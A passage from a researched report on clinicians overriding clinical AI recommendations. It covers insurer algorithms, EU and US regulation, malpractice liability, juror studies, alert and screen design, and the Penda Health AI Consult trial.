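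A US Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage insurers provides better evidence of a change. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with greater automation of the insurer's reviews, but the figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict or show how many denials were wrong.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. Those claims rest on the insurer's own plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had in fact made them. Other institutions' promises that a human will decide can also become enforceable, and an internal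 target for how often staff agree with the algorithm is evidence that the institution did not keep its promise.

If clinicians must agree with the AI, their agreement doesn't show whether the AI is right. But agreement targets are tempting for hospitals too, because they appear to reward consistency, and payment incentives can have a similar effect without a written target.

### What the law requires

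The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal requirement for override authority. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that probably includes most AI for diagnosis, decision support and triage, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

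The word "authority" matters most for an override policy. A hospital that named its nurses as the overseers of a sepsis model, but forbade them to depart from its protocol without a doctor's approval, would struggle to show that the nurses had authority. If it named the doctors instead, they would have to see the alerts in time to act on them. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

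The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, giving hospitals longer to prepare (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

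US federal law addresses the matter through rules on the software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device, which frees them from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 keeps the independent-review condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise eligible program that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its 2022 guidance had expected such programs to offer a list of options.

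The FDA's test is whether a clinician *could* check the program's reasoning. It does not require the hospital to give clinicians the time to do so, or the right to disagree. A program can therefore avoid FDA review because clinicians are able to question it, even if the rules of the hospital using it discourage them from doing so.

The rules on human review are more direct for insurers. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but that they must consider the individual patient's condition and cannot end care based on the prediction alone. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care because it is not medically necessary. Arizona has required a medical director to review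 each such denial individually since July 2026.

These insurance laws require human review of denials but generally let insurers automate approvals, which treats a wrongful denial as worse than a needless approval. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted a policy that would go further. The AMA wants insurers to disclose how their tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision, and it supports regular audits.

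A few states also regulate clinicians' own use of AI. Texas allows practitioners to use it for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and Illinois forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. These laws specify who must review the AI's output but provide much less detail about what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with it. A physician who signs whatever the software proposes may still formally comply.

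### Who pays when a patient is harmed

In most US malpractice cases, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports on a 2019 analysis in the medical journal JAMA by the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues, which concluded that doctors who use AI risk liability mainly when they depart from that standard. Accepting the AI's recommendation is legally safe when it matches the usual treatment, but overriding it is safer when it is unusual, even if the AI is right. The law thus encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

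That incentive may weaken. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may evolve to include AI. Once most competent doctors consult a tool before reading a scan, a doctor who ignores it will find that decision harder to justify.

Patients who try to sue the developer face other obstacles. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who co-wrote a report on the subject, said that patients may be unable to learn how the product works or prove that it caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and developer may blame each other, and their contracts may already have shifted liability between them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama case over a patient's death because its licence left final medical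 decisions to doctors.

A clause giving clinicians the final say can therefore protect nurses who disagree with the software, as at UMass Memorial, or the company that made it, as in the Alabama licence. A hospital that grants its staff the final say should check whether its contract with the supplier uses the same phrase to make those staff liable.

An AMA issue brief from late 2026 assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief also targets contract clauses that protect vendors from claims, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable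 when clinical AI harms patients*.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when a patient is harmed even though the physician used an AI product as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require staff to use a particular product to answer for that product's errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals are not law. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems. But the AMA's principle about required use is sound, because an organisation that removes a clinician's choice has made the decision itself.

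The Shenzhen hospital has written its own rules on who is responsible for what. Its ethics committee approved them, and patients see them when they consent to AI-assisted care. Developers answer for proven design flaws, inadequate training data and known errors that they fail to fix. The hospital answers for training, deployment and audit logs. Clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation, or skips the required checks, is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician were both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together.

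| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | No error to answer for | Shared review, or developer liable for a proven flaw |
| Clinician overrides | Clinician liable for any harm | No error if the clinician was right; shared review if not |

These rules make acceptance the safer choice for the clinician. Suppose that a wrong override brings her the full blame, that a wrong acceptance brings her only a share *k* of it, and that the harm to the patient is equally bad in both cases. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is wrong. Overriding carries an expected blame of 1 − *q*, and accepting carries *kq*, so she protects herself by overriding only when

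*q* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If a clinician would bear half as much blame for wrongly accepting the AI's advice as for wrongly overriding it, then to minimize the blame she expects, she should override only when she is more than 67% sure that the AI is wrong. The patient would be better off if she overrode whenever she was more than 50% sure. When she is between 50% and 67% sure, she therefore has an incentive to accept advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

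The word "correct" is also a problem, because nobody at the bedside knows whether the recommendation is correct. A doctor may override for a good reason and turn out to be wrong, or accept carelessly and be right. It would be fairer to judge both overrides and acceptances by whether they were reasonable given what the clinician knew at the time.

### How jurors judge the choice

Few courts have yet judged a clinician's response to AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants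 judged how reasonable the doctor's decision had been.

Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a non-standard recommendation and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Jurors may therefore be more willing to forgive a doctor who follows unusual AI advice than the legal analysis by Price and colleagues suggests.

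In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some read that the radiologist used no AI, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

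| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overriding a correct AI finding than when no AI was used, by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped the radiologist little, and the difference from using no AI could have been due to chance. Participants were more lenient toward a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms, particularly in the brain-bleed case.

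Both studies used short written scenarios. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts, but doctors and their lawyers can notice the direction of the results without exact figures.

They point toward *defensive acceptance*, in which a clinician follows the AI mainly to avoid blame. The radiologist study tested only missed illness, so its only lesson is not to dismiss an alarm. It gives a doctor no reason to accept an AI's reassurance about a patient who worries her, because at least half of the participants would still side with the patient if an illness were missed. A clinician who wants to avoid a lawsuit will escalate whenever she is worried or the AI raises an alarm, which is a safety stance regardless of the hospital's written policy.

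A hospital with a parsimony stance should expect this pressure. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the parsimony hospital misses 46 cases of illness. In 26 of them, the AI also advised holding back. In the other 20, the AI advised escalation and a clinician overrode it, as the hospital's policy required. The records of those 20 patients show that the software was right and the clinician was wrong. If the hospital moved the AI's cut-off to match its own, the same 46 patients would go untreated, but no clinician would have overridden a correct alarm to follow the policy. Responsibility for the misses would lie more visibly with the hospital, which chose the cut-off.

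Hospitals can also reduce defensive acceptance by stating in writing that they will defend a reasonable override and that following the AI does not excuse an unreasonable acceptance. They can keep the tool's false-alarm rate on file as well, since the radiologist study suggests that jurors take it into account.

### Can a busy clinician be the safety check?

All of these rules assume that a clinician with authority to override a bad suggestion will notice that it is bad, which critics doubt. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the decision and reassuring the patient, and if the AI was right, the diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may be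 liable.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who already work at the limits of their time and attention. Price, whose earlier analysis described the legal incentives, agrees. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he writes that research increasingly shows that doctors are poorly prepared for this burden, and that making the physician finally responsible "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the Lancet, calls human oversight symbolic reassurance, partly because a clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot detect a pattern of harm to a particular group.

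Nurses may have the least control. Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

The experimental evidence supports part of this criticism. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI for diagnosis. Doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and physicians trained in how AI works still followed erroneous advice. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they had become used to working with it, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, it would be rash to assume that a training course will enable clinicians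 to catch the AI's errors reliably.

Some writers conclude that humans should no longer take part in clinical decisions made with AI. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI alone may come to outperform doctors who use it. A randomized trial that Sánchez reviews provides some evidence for this. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current model could have a larger lead.

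If overrides mostly replace right answers with wrong ones, a policy that makes them easy will harm patients. But written cases favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the findings that matter. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack much of what clinicians see, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart's catheter is the kind of detail that a written case would include and a sepsis alert may miss. In a survey that eMarketer reports, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. They would resist a policy that removed it, but the survey does not show which policy would be safest.

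A more practical reply is to keep the clinician but redesign the job. In *Clinician in the AI Loop*, Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical software, accepts the criticism but expects clinician review to remain for many products. It argues that these tools should work alongside clinicians during a task rather than give them an extra checking step at the end.

Breast screening offers the strongest support for this reply. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload does not seem to have made radiologists miss more of the dangerous cases. But screening is a narrow task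 with a clear question, and the result may not apply in a crowded emergency department.

Critics and defenders can agree that clinician review should not be the only safeguard. A nurse can reject one bad alert, but she cannot withdraw the tool or tell from her own patients whether it is failing across the hospital. The institution can do both. For about a year, UC Davis Health tested BioButton, a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. The nurses found the alerts vague, and Beebe, who was also their union representative, told Scientific American that they usually recognised the sickest patients sooner than the device did. UC Davis decided that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors and did not adopt the device.

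## Building the policy into screens and daily routines

Even a clinician with full authority to override the AI works through a screen that someone else designed. The design determines whether she sees the AI's suggestion before forming her own view, how many clicks each response takes, and whether she can continue without responding. Managers also influence her through coaching and performance figures. Each of these choices makes one response easier than another, and so favours accepting, overriding or deferring.

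### Who commits first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI go first with having the clinician go first. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them.

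The AI-first group scored 85%. The clinician-first group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would change a patient's care.

That result favours showing the AI's answer first, but the AI scored 87% on its own. When the AI is usually right, any design that leads physicians to agree with it more often will raise their average score, and the average doesn't show how they do when it is wrong. The clinician-first design at least allows a comparison of each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's view. Scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nobody can calculate these figures for the AI-first group, because there is no record of what those physicians would have decided alone.

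The physician's answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A physician who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may therefore just get their own opinion back. The software can avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has committed to an answer.

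*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first can make people less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and they tend to find such systems less useful. Time pressure seems to increase the influence of whichever opinion came first. In one experiment under time pressure, people answered faster and with similar accuracy when the advice came first, but the participants were not medical experts.

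Mastrianni and colleagues then tested 35 clinicians on timed scenarios of badly injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI support, although some recommendations were deliberately wrong. The recommendation did not slow them down. It appeared at the end of each scenario, so many participants had already made a decision and used the recommendation to check it.

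Showing the AI's suggestion first makes it easier to accept and supports whatever stance is built into the AI's cut-offs. Asking for the clinician's judgement first makes the suggestion easier to override. This order suits a deferral stance because a recorded disagreement can prompt a recheck. It can also protect a safety stance against false reassurance, since a nurse who has already entered level 2 has her own judgement to defend when the AI proposes level 3.

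### What the screen has already filled in

Preselecting an option makes it even easier to accept, including by accident. The blood pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* came with orders already ticked. Doctors who clicked "accept" still had to sign the orders, and they signed only about a third of them, but four signed drug orders appear to have been mistakes. One was discovered when a patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on the visit summary and wrote to the doctor.

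Gentler forms of preselection may have no effect. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six tools for the care of older adults, including a medication list with guideline-preferred drugs at the top. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to a diabetes guideline rose by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomized trial found no effect.

A screen can also preselect no option and require the clinician to choose. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* summarizes a US trial of such a prompt for statins, which lower cholesterol, among 158 primary care clinicians and 4,131 patients. The prompt, combined with monthly feedback comparing clinicians with their peers, raised the share of patients who started a statin by 5.5 percentage points. But in an earlier trial that *Learnings from Implementation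 Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* cites, neither active nor passive prompts changed statin prescribing among 82 cardiologists.

A choice with no preselected option favours neither acceptance nor overriding, but it prevents clinicians from holding back simply by doing nothing. It therefore suits a safety stance when the feared error is an omission. Pre-filling the AI's triage level favours the AI's suggestion, while pre-filling the more urgent of the AI's and the nurse's levels would build in a safety stance.

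### A written reason for doing more

The best-known test of requiring clinicians to give reasons was a trial of antibiotic prescribing published in JAMA in 2016. It enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and covered illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as colds, acute bronchitis and flu. In one arm, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic anyway saw a prompt to type a justification.

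*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the prompt worked in a pilot of the same method. The clinician's justification went into the patient's chart, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the chart showed that none was given. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a justification.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the justification arm and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for only about 7 of the 18 percentage points. The pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had found a fall of similar size but could not link it to any one intervention. A hospital that measured only its own before-and-after figures could easily credit a prompt with a decline that was already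 under way.

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, extended the method to tests. They randomly assigned 60 practices with 371 clinicians, all in one Chicago-area health system, to brief education alone or education plus alerts. The alerts appeared when a clinician ordered a prostate cancer blood test for a man over 75, or a urine test for an older woman without a specific reason. Each alert displayed a warning about harms and a request for a justification, which the clinician could leave blank.

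After 18 months, the annual rate of prostate tests had fallen by 8.7 per 100 patients relative to the education-only group, and the rate of unexplained urine tests by 5.5. Some of the drop in unexplained urine tests may reflect better paperwork, because a test counted as unexplained only if the chart contained no relevant diagnosis. A third alert warned about overly aggressive diabetes treatment but did not prompt clinicians for a reason, and the rate of such treatment fell by only 1.4 per 100. The reason may matter more than the warning, but stopping a drug that a patient already takes is also harder than not ordering a test.

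The diabetes alert also had a downside. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, very high readings became more common, by about 0.5 per 100. Emergency visits for high blood sugar did not increase.

In all of these cases, the added friction encouraged parsimony by making it easier for clinicians to hold back than to do more. The antibiotic rule was particularly well suited to this approach because clinicians who disagreed with it were usually wrong. AI suggestions rarely deserve that much confidence across all patients.

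### Alerts that block work

In 2006, researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested a much stronger form of friction. They wanted to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hospitals' standard practice or a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians could not click past the stop and had to take further steps to place the order, usually calling the pharmacy.

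Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients in the hard-stop group who needed one of the drugs immediately got it late (warfarin for two, the antibiotic for the other two). Penn Medicine, whose researchers led the trial, reports that its review board halted the study after six months because of these delays, although none of the four came to harm.

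Across 194 alerts, the hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate. There was one known delay for every 21 extra dropped orders. The hard stop could still be worthwhile if it prevented several serious bleeds. The trial could not show whether it did, because it counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, regardless of what happened to the patient.

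A hard stop makes accepting an AI suggestion the only easy response. Overriding it takes longer, which delays the patient's care even when the clinician is certain. Hard stops therefore suit suggestions that are almost never wrong, or treatments that can safely wait. Models that estimate risk for a varied group of patients are seldom that accurate, and emergency treatment can seldom be delayed safely.

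A soft stop is an alert that interrupts clinicians but lets them continue after clicking or giving a reason. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a randomized trial in which a statistical model identified patients who might need a suicide risk assessment. The alert interrupted the clinician in some of the 596 encounters and appeared without interrupting in the rest. Clinicians decided to screen far more often when it interrupted. They documented an assessment in 22% of those encounters, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier, but still passed most of the interrupting alerts without assessing the patient.

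*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomized trials only for interruptive alerts, since the favourable studies of passive alerts were not randomized. But making every alert interruptive would demand more attention than clinicians have. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system whose inpatient staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which leaves little time to do more than close it.

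Letting staff postpone an alert doesn't necessarily reduce their workload. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed an alert saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert reappeared later. The study suggests longer gaps between reminders, or a limit of two or three per visit.

### What colleagues can see

In another arm of the 2016 antibiotic trial, clinicians saw no pop-ups but received monthly emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers. Their rate fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, a drop about 5 percentage points larger than in the control practices.

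The emails' effect also lasted longer. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that in the year after the researchers ended the interventions, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been asked for justifications. That was no longer clearly lower than the 11.8% in the control practices. Among clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails, it rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. The researchers suggested that clinicians soon noticed the prompts were gone, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

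After the alerts in the trial by Persell and colleagues ended, prostate testing rose again within a year while urine testing stayed low, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). An institution that relies on friction such as alerts should expect to keep using it, perhaps less often, and to check what happens when a software update removes it.

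Visibility makes it easier for clinicians to choose whichever response managers and colleagues treat as good practice. The antibiotic emails scored clinicians against a guideline backed by strong evidence. If they had scored clinicians on agreement with an AI instead, the emails would have been a milder form of naviHealth's target.

### Same model, different routine: Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows how much a routine can change how clinicians respond to AI suggestions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in a patient's record during the visit. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

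In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically. The designers first planned to check the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. So they moved the check to when the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis.

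The new version returned one of three colours. Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick. Yellow meant a moderate concern and appeared as a bell, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red meant a serious concern and produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. This was a soft stop, because she could then leave her decision as it was.

The model's instructions contained much of Penda's policy, including examples showing that missing vital signs deserved a red alert. Penda relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history because the model was raising more red alerts than clinicians could reasonably act on.

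From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. Managers mainly tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last response on any part of the record was still red. If a clinician fixed the problem, the software checked again and the red usually cleared.

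In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda's reviewers judged the red alerts generally sound. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says clinicians often ignored them because they did not know how important the alerts were.

In March, Penda began to manage how clinicians responded to the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician learned their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in, and many were surprised. Managers praised those who did well. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

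The share of visits left with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid red alerts in the first place. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group.

The improvement cannot all be attributed to coaching, because the software around the model also changed. During the first month, Penda adjusted the instructions and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Before then, red alerts had not always appeared. But the model stayed the same, and it had little effect on the left-in-red rate until Penda changed how staff encountered its advice.

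Independent physicians who reviewed 5,666 of the visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, found that care had improved as well. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

The reviewers' findings also show what the left-in-red rate leaves out:

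| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Red was a useful warning, since errors were about twice as common under red as under green. Yet nearly a third of the visits left in red on treatment had no treatment error, and more than half of those left in red on diagnosis had no diagnostic error. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. The left-in-red rate counts a justified override like that as a failure. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left nothing in red. Some of them may have had no false alarms, but others had probably accepted wrong advice or reworded their notes until the red warning cleared. Green was also weak reassurance,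 since one in three green visits had a treatment error.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which adds more than an hour over 20 patients. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients, so it is unclear whether the tool helped patients recover. Penda has since begun a randomized trial to measure patient outcomes.

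Two patients died, one in each group, after visits in which the tool had produced red alerts. In the group without access to the tool, the clinician could not see the alerts. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen whose visit came early in the rollout, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. If a log does not record whether an alert reached the clinician, reviewers cannot tell an override from a display fault.

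### Friction on one side

Asking for a reason only when staff override the AI gives the institution a record to review. But the extra effort is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so it discourages good overrides as well as bad ones.

Suppose that acting on the wrong choice causes a loss *L*, whether the clinician wrongly accepts or wrongly overrides, and that typing a reason costs her an effort *f*, measured in the same unit. With *q* again as the probability that the AI is wrong, accepting has an expected loss of *qL* and overriding has one of (1 − *q*)*L* + *f*, so she will override only when

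*q* > 1/2 + *f*/(2*L*).

If the effort of filling in a text box weighs one fifth as much as the loss from a wrong decision, a nurse needs to be more than 60% sure that the AI is wrong before she overrides it, instead of 50%. That effort is tiny by comparison when the stakes feel high, so the text box will not stop a nurse who is sure that a patient is dying. It is more likely to stop one who has a mild doubt at the end of a long shift.

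Whether this does harm overall depends on how good the overrides were. Take 1,000 suggestions and clinicians who, without friction, override 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Suppose that a required reason then removes a third of all overrides:

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time, no friction | 40 | 90 | 130 |
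| AI right 90% of the time, friction on overriding | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| AI right 80% of the time, no friction | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| AI right 80% of the time, friction on overriding | 120 | 53 | 173 |

Clinicians accept 50% more wrong advice in both cases. Total errors still fall with the better AI, because most of the overrides were mistakes, but rise with the weaker AI, because most of the overrides were correct. Real friction may work somewhat better, since it probably deters the least confident overrides first. But a hospital should read a sample of its overrides before making overriding harder. For the drug-allergy alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers often judged nearly all overrides appropriate, so friction would mostly have obstructed good decisions.

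One remedy is to require the same step for accepting and overriding. If accepting also takes effort *f*, the effort cancels out and the clinician is back to overriding at 50%. But Penda's software produced more than 8,000 responses a day, and spending ten seconds on a reason for each would take staff about 22 hours a day. People who are asked for reasons that often will stop thinking about them, like the Alabama prescribers who chose whichever reason was the default. Deferral needs a step too, because if it is the only response without one, as in the blood pressure alert, staff may use it to avoid explaining themselves.

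It is more practical to save the step for cases where an error would be serious, and to attach it to the level of care instead of to agreement with the AI. The antibiotic trial worked this way, since clinicians had to justify the prescription itself. Applied to AI suggestions, the rule depends on the stance:

| Stance | Ask for a reason when the clinician | Let through without one |
|---|---|---|
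| Safety | Chooses the less urgent option, whether or not the AI suggested it | The more urgent option |
| Parsimony | Chooses the more intensive option, whether or not the AI suggested it | The less intensive option |
| Deferral | Acts at once although the AI and the clinician disagree | A recheck or a call to a named colleague |

Suppose a nurse has recorded that a woman with a fever is confused, and the AI suggests level 3. Under the safety rule, if the nurse is about to accept that suggestion, the screen displays a prompt for the nurse to explain why level 3 is safe. If the nurse chooses level 2 instead, she can go straight on to the next patient.

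## Arranging deferral and second opinions

Telling a clinician to recheck or call a colleague helps the patient only if the colleague answers in time and somebody then makes the decision. A deferral policy has to provide for both in advance, because a nurse with a full waiting room cannot negotiate them for each patient.

### The steps of a deferral

The policy first has to define what triggers a deferral or second opinion. Disagreement with the AI is the obvious trigger, but only when it would change the patient's care. In the triage system that Levin and colleagues describe, patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to the same fast-track area, so a nurse who picks level 5 when the AI suggests level 4 has little reason to seek a second opinion. The choice between levels 2 and 3, however, decides whether the patient waits. Other possible triggers are a probability inside the deferral band, an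 AI that withholds its suggestion, and the clinician's own doubt, even when she agrees with the AI.

The policy also has to specify who gives the second opinion. A named role, such as the physician in charge of the shift, works better than "a senior colleague", which may leave no particular person responsible. Ideally, whoever gives the opinion can examine the patient, since a colleague who reads the same incomplete record may repeat the same mistake.

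A colleague giving a second opinion should usually form a view before seeing the AI's suggestion or the first clinician's decision. Otherwise the second opinion may largely repeat one of them. Once the colleague has recorded a view, all three can be compared.

The time limit for a second opinion should depend on how fast the patient could get worse. Until it expires, staff can do whatever would be right under either answer, such as repeating vital signs or taking blood. They also have to assign the patient an urgency level while she waits, and that choice depends on the institution's stance. A hospital that keeps her at the more urgent level until the colleague arrives is temporarily applying a safety stance.

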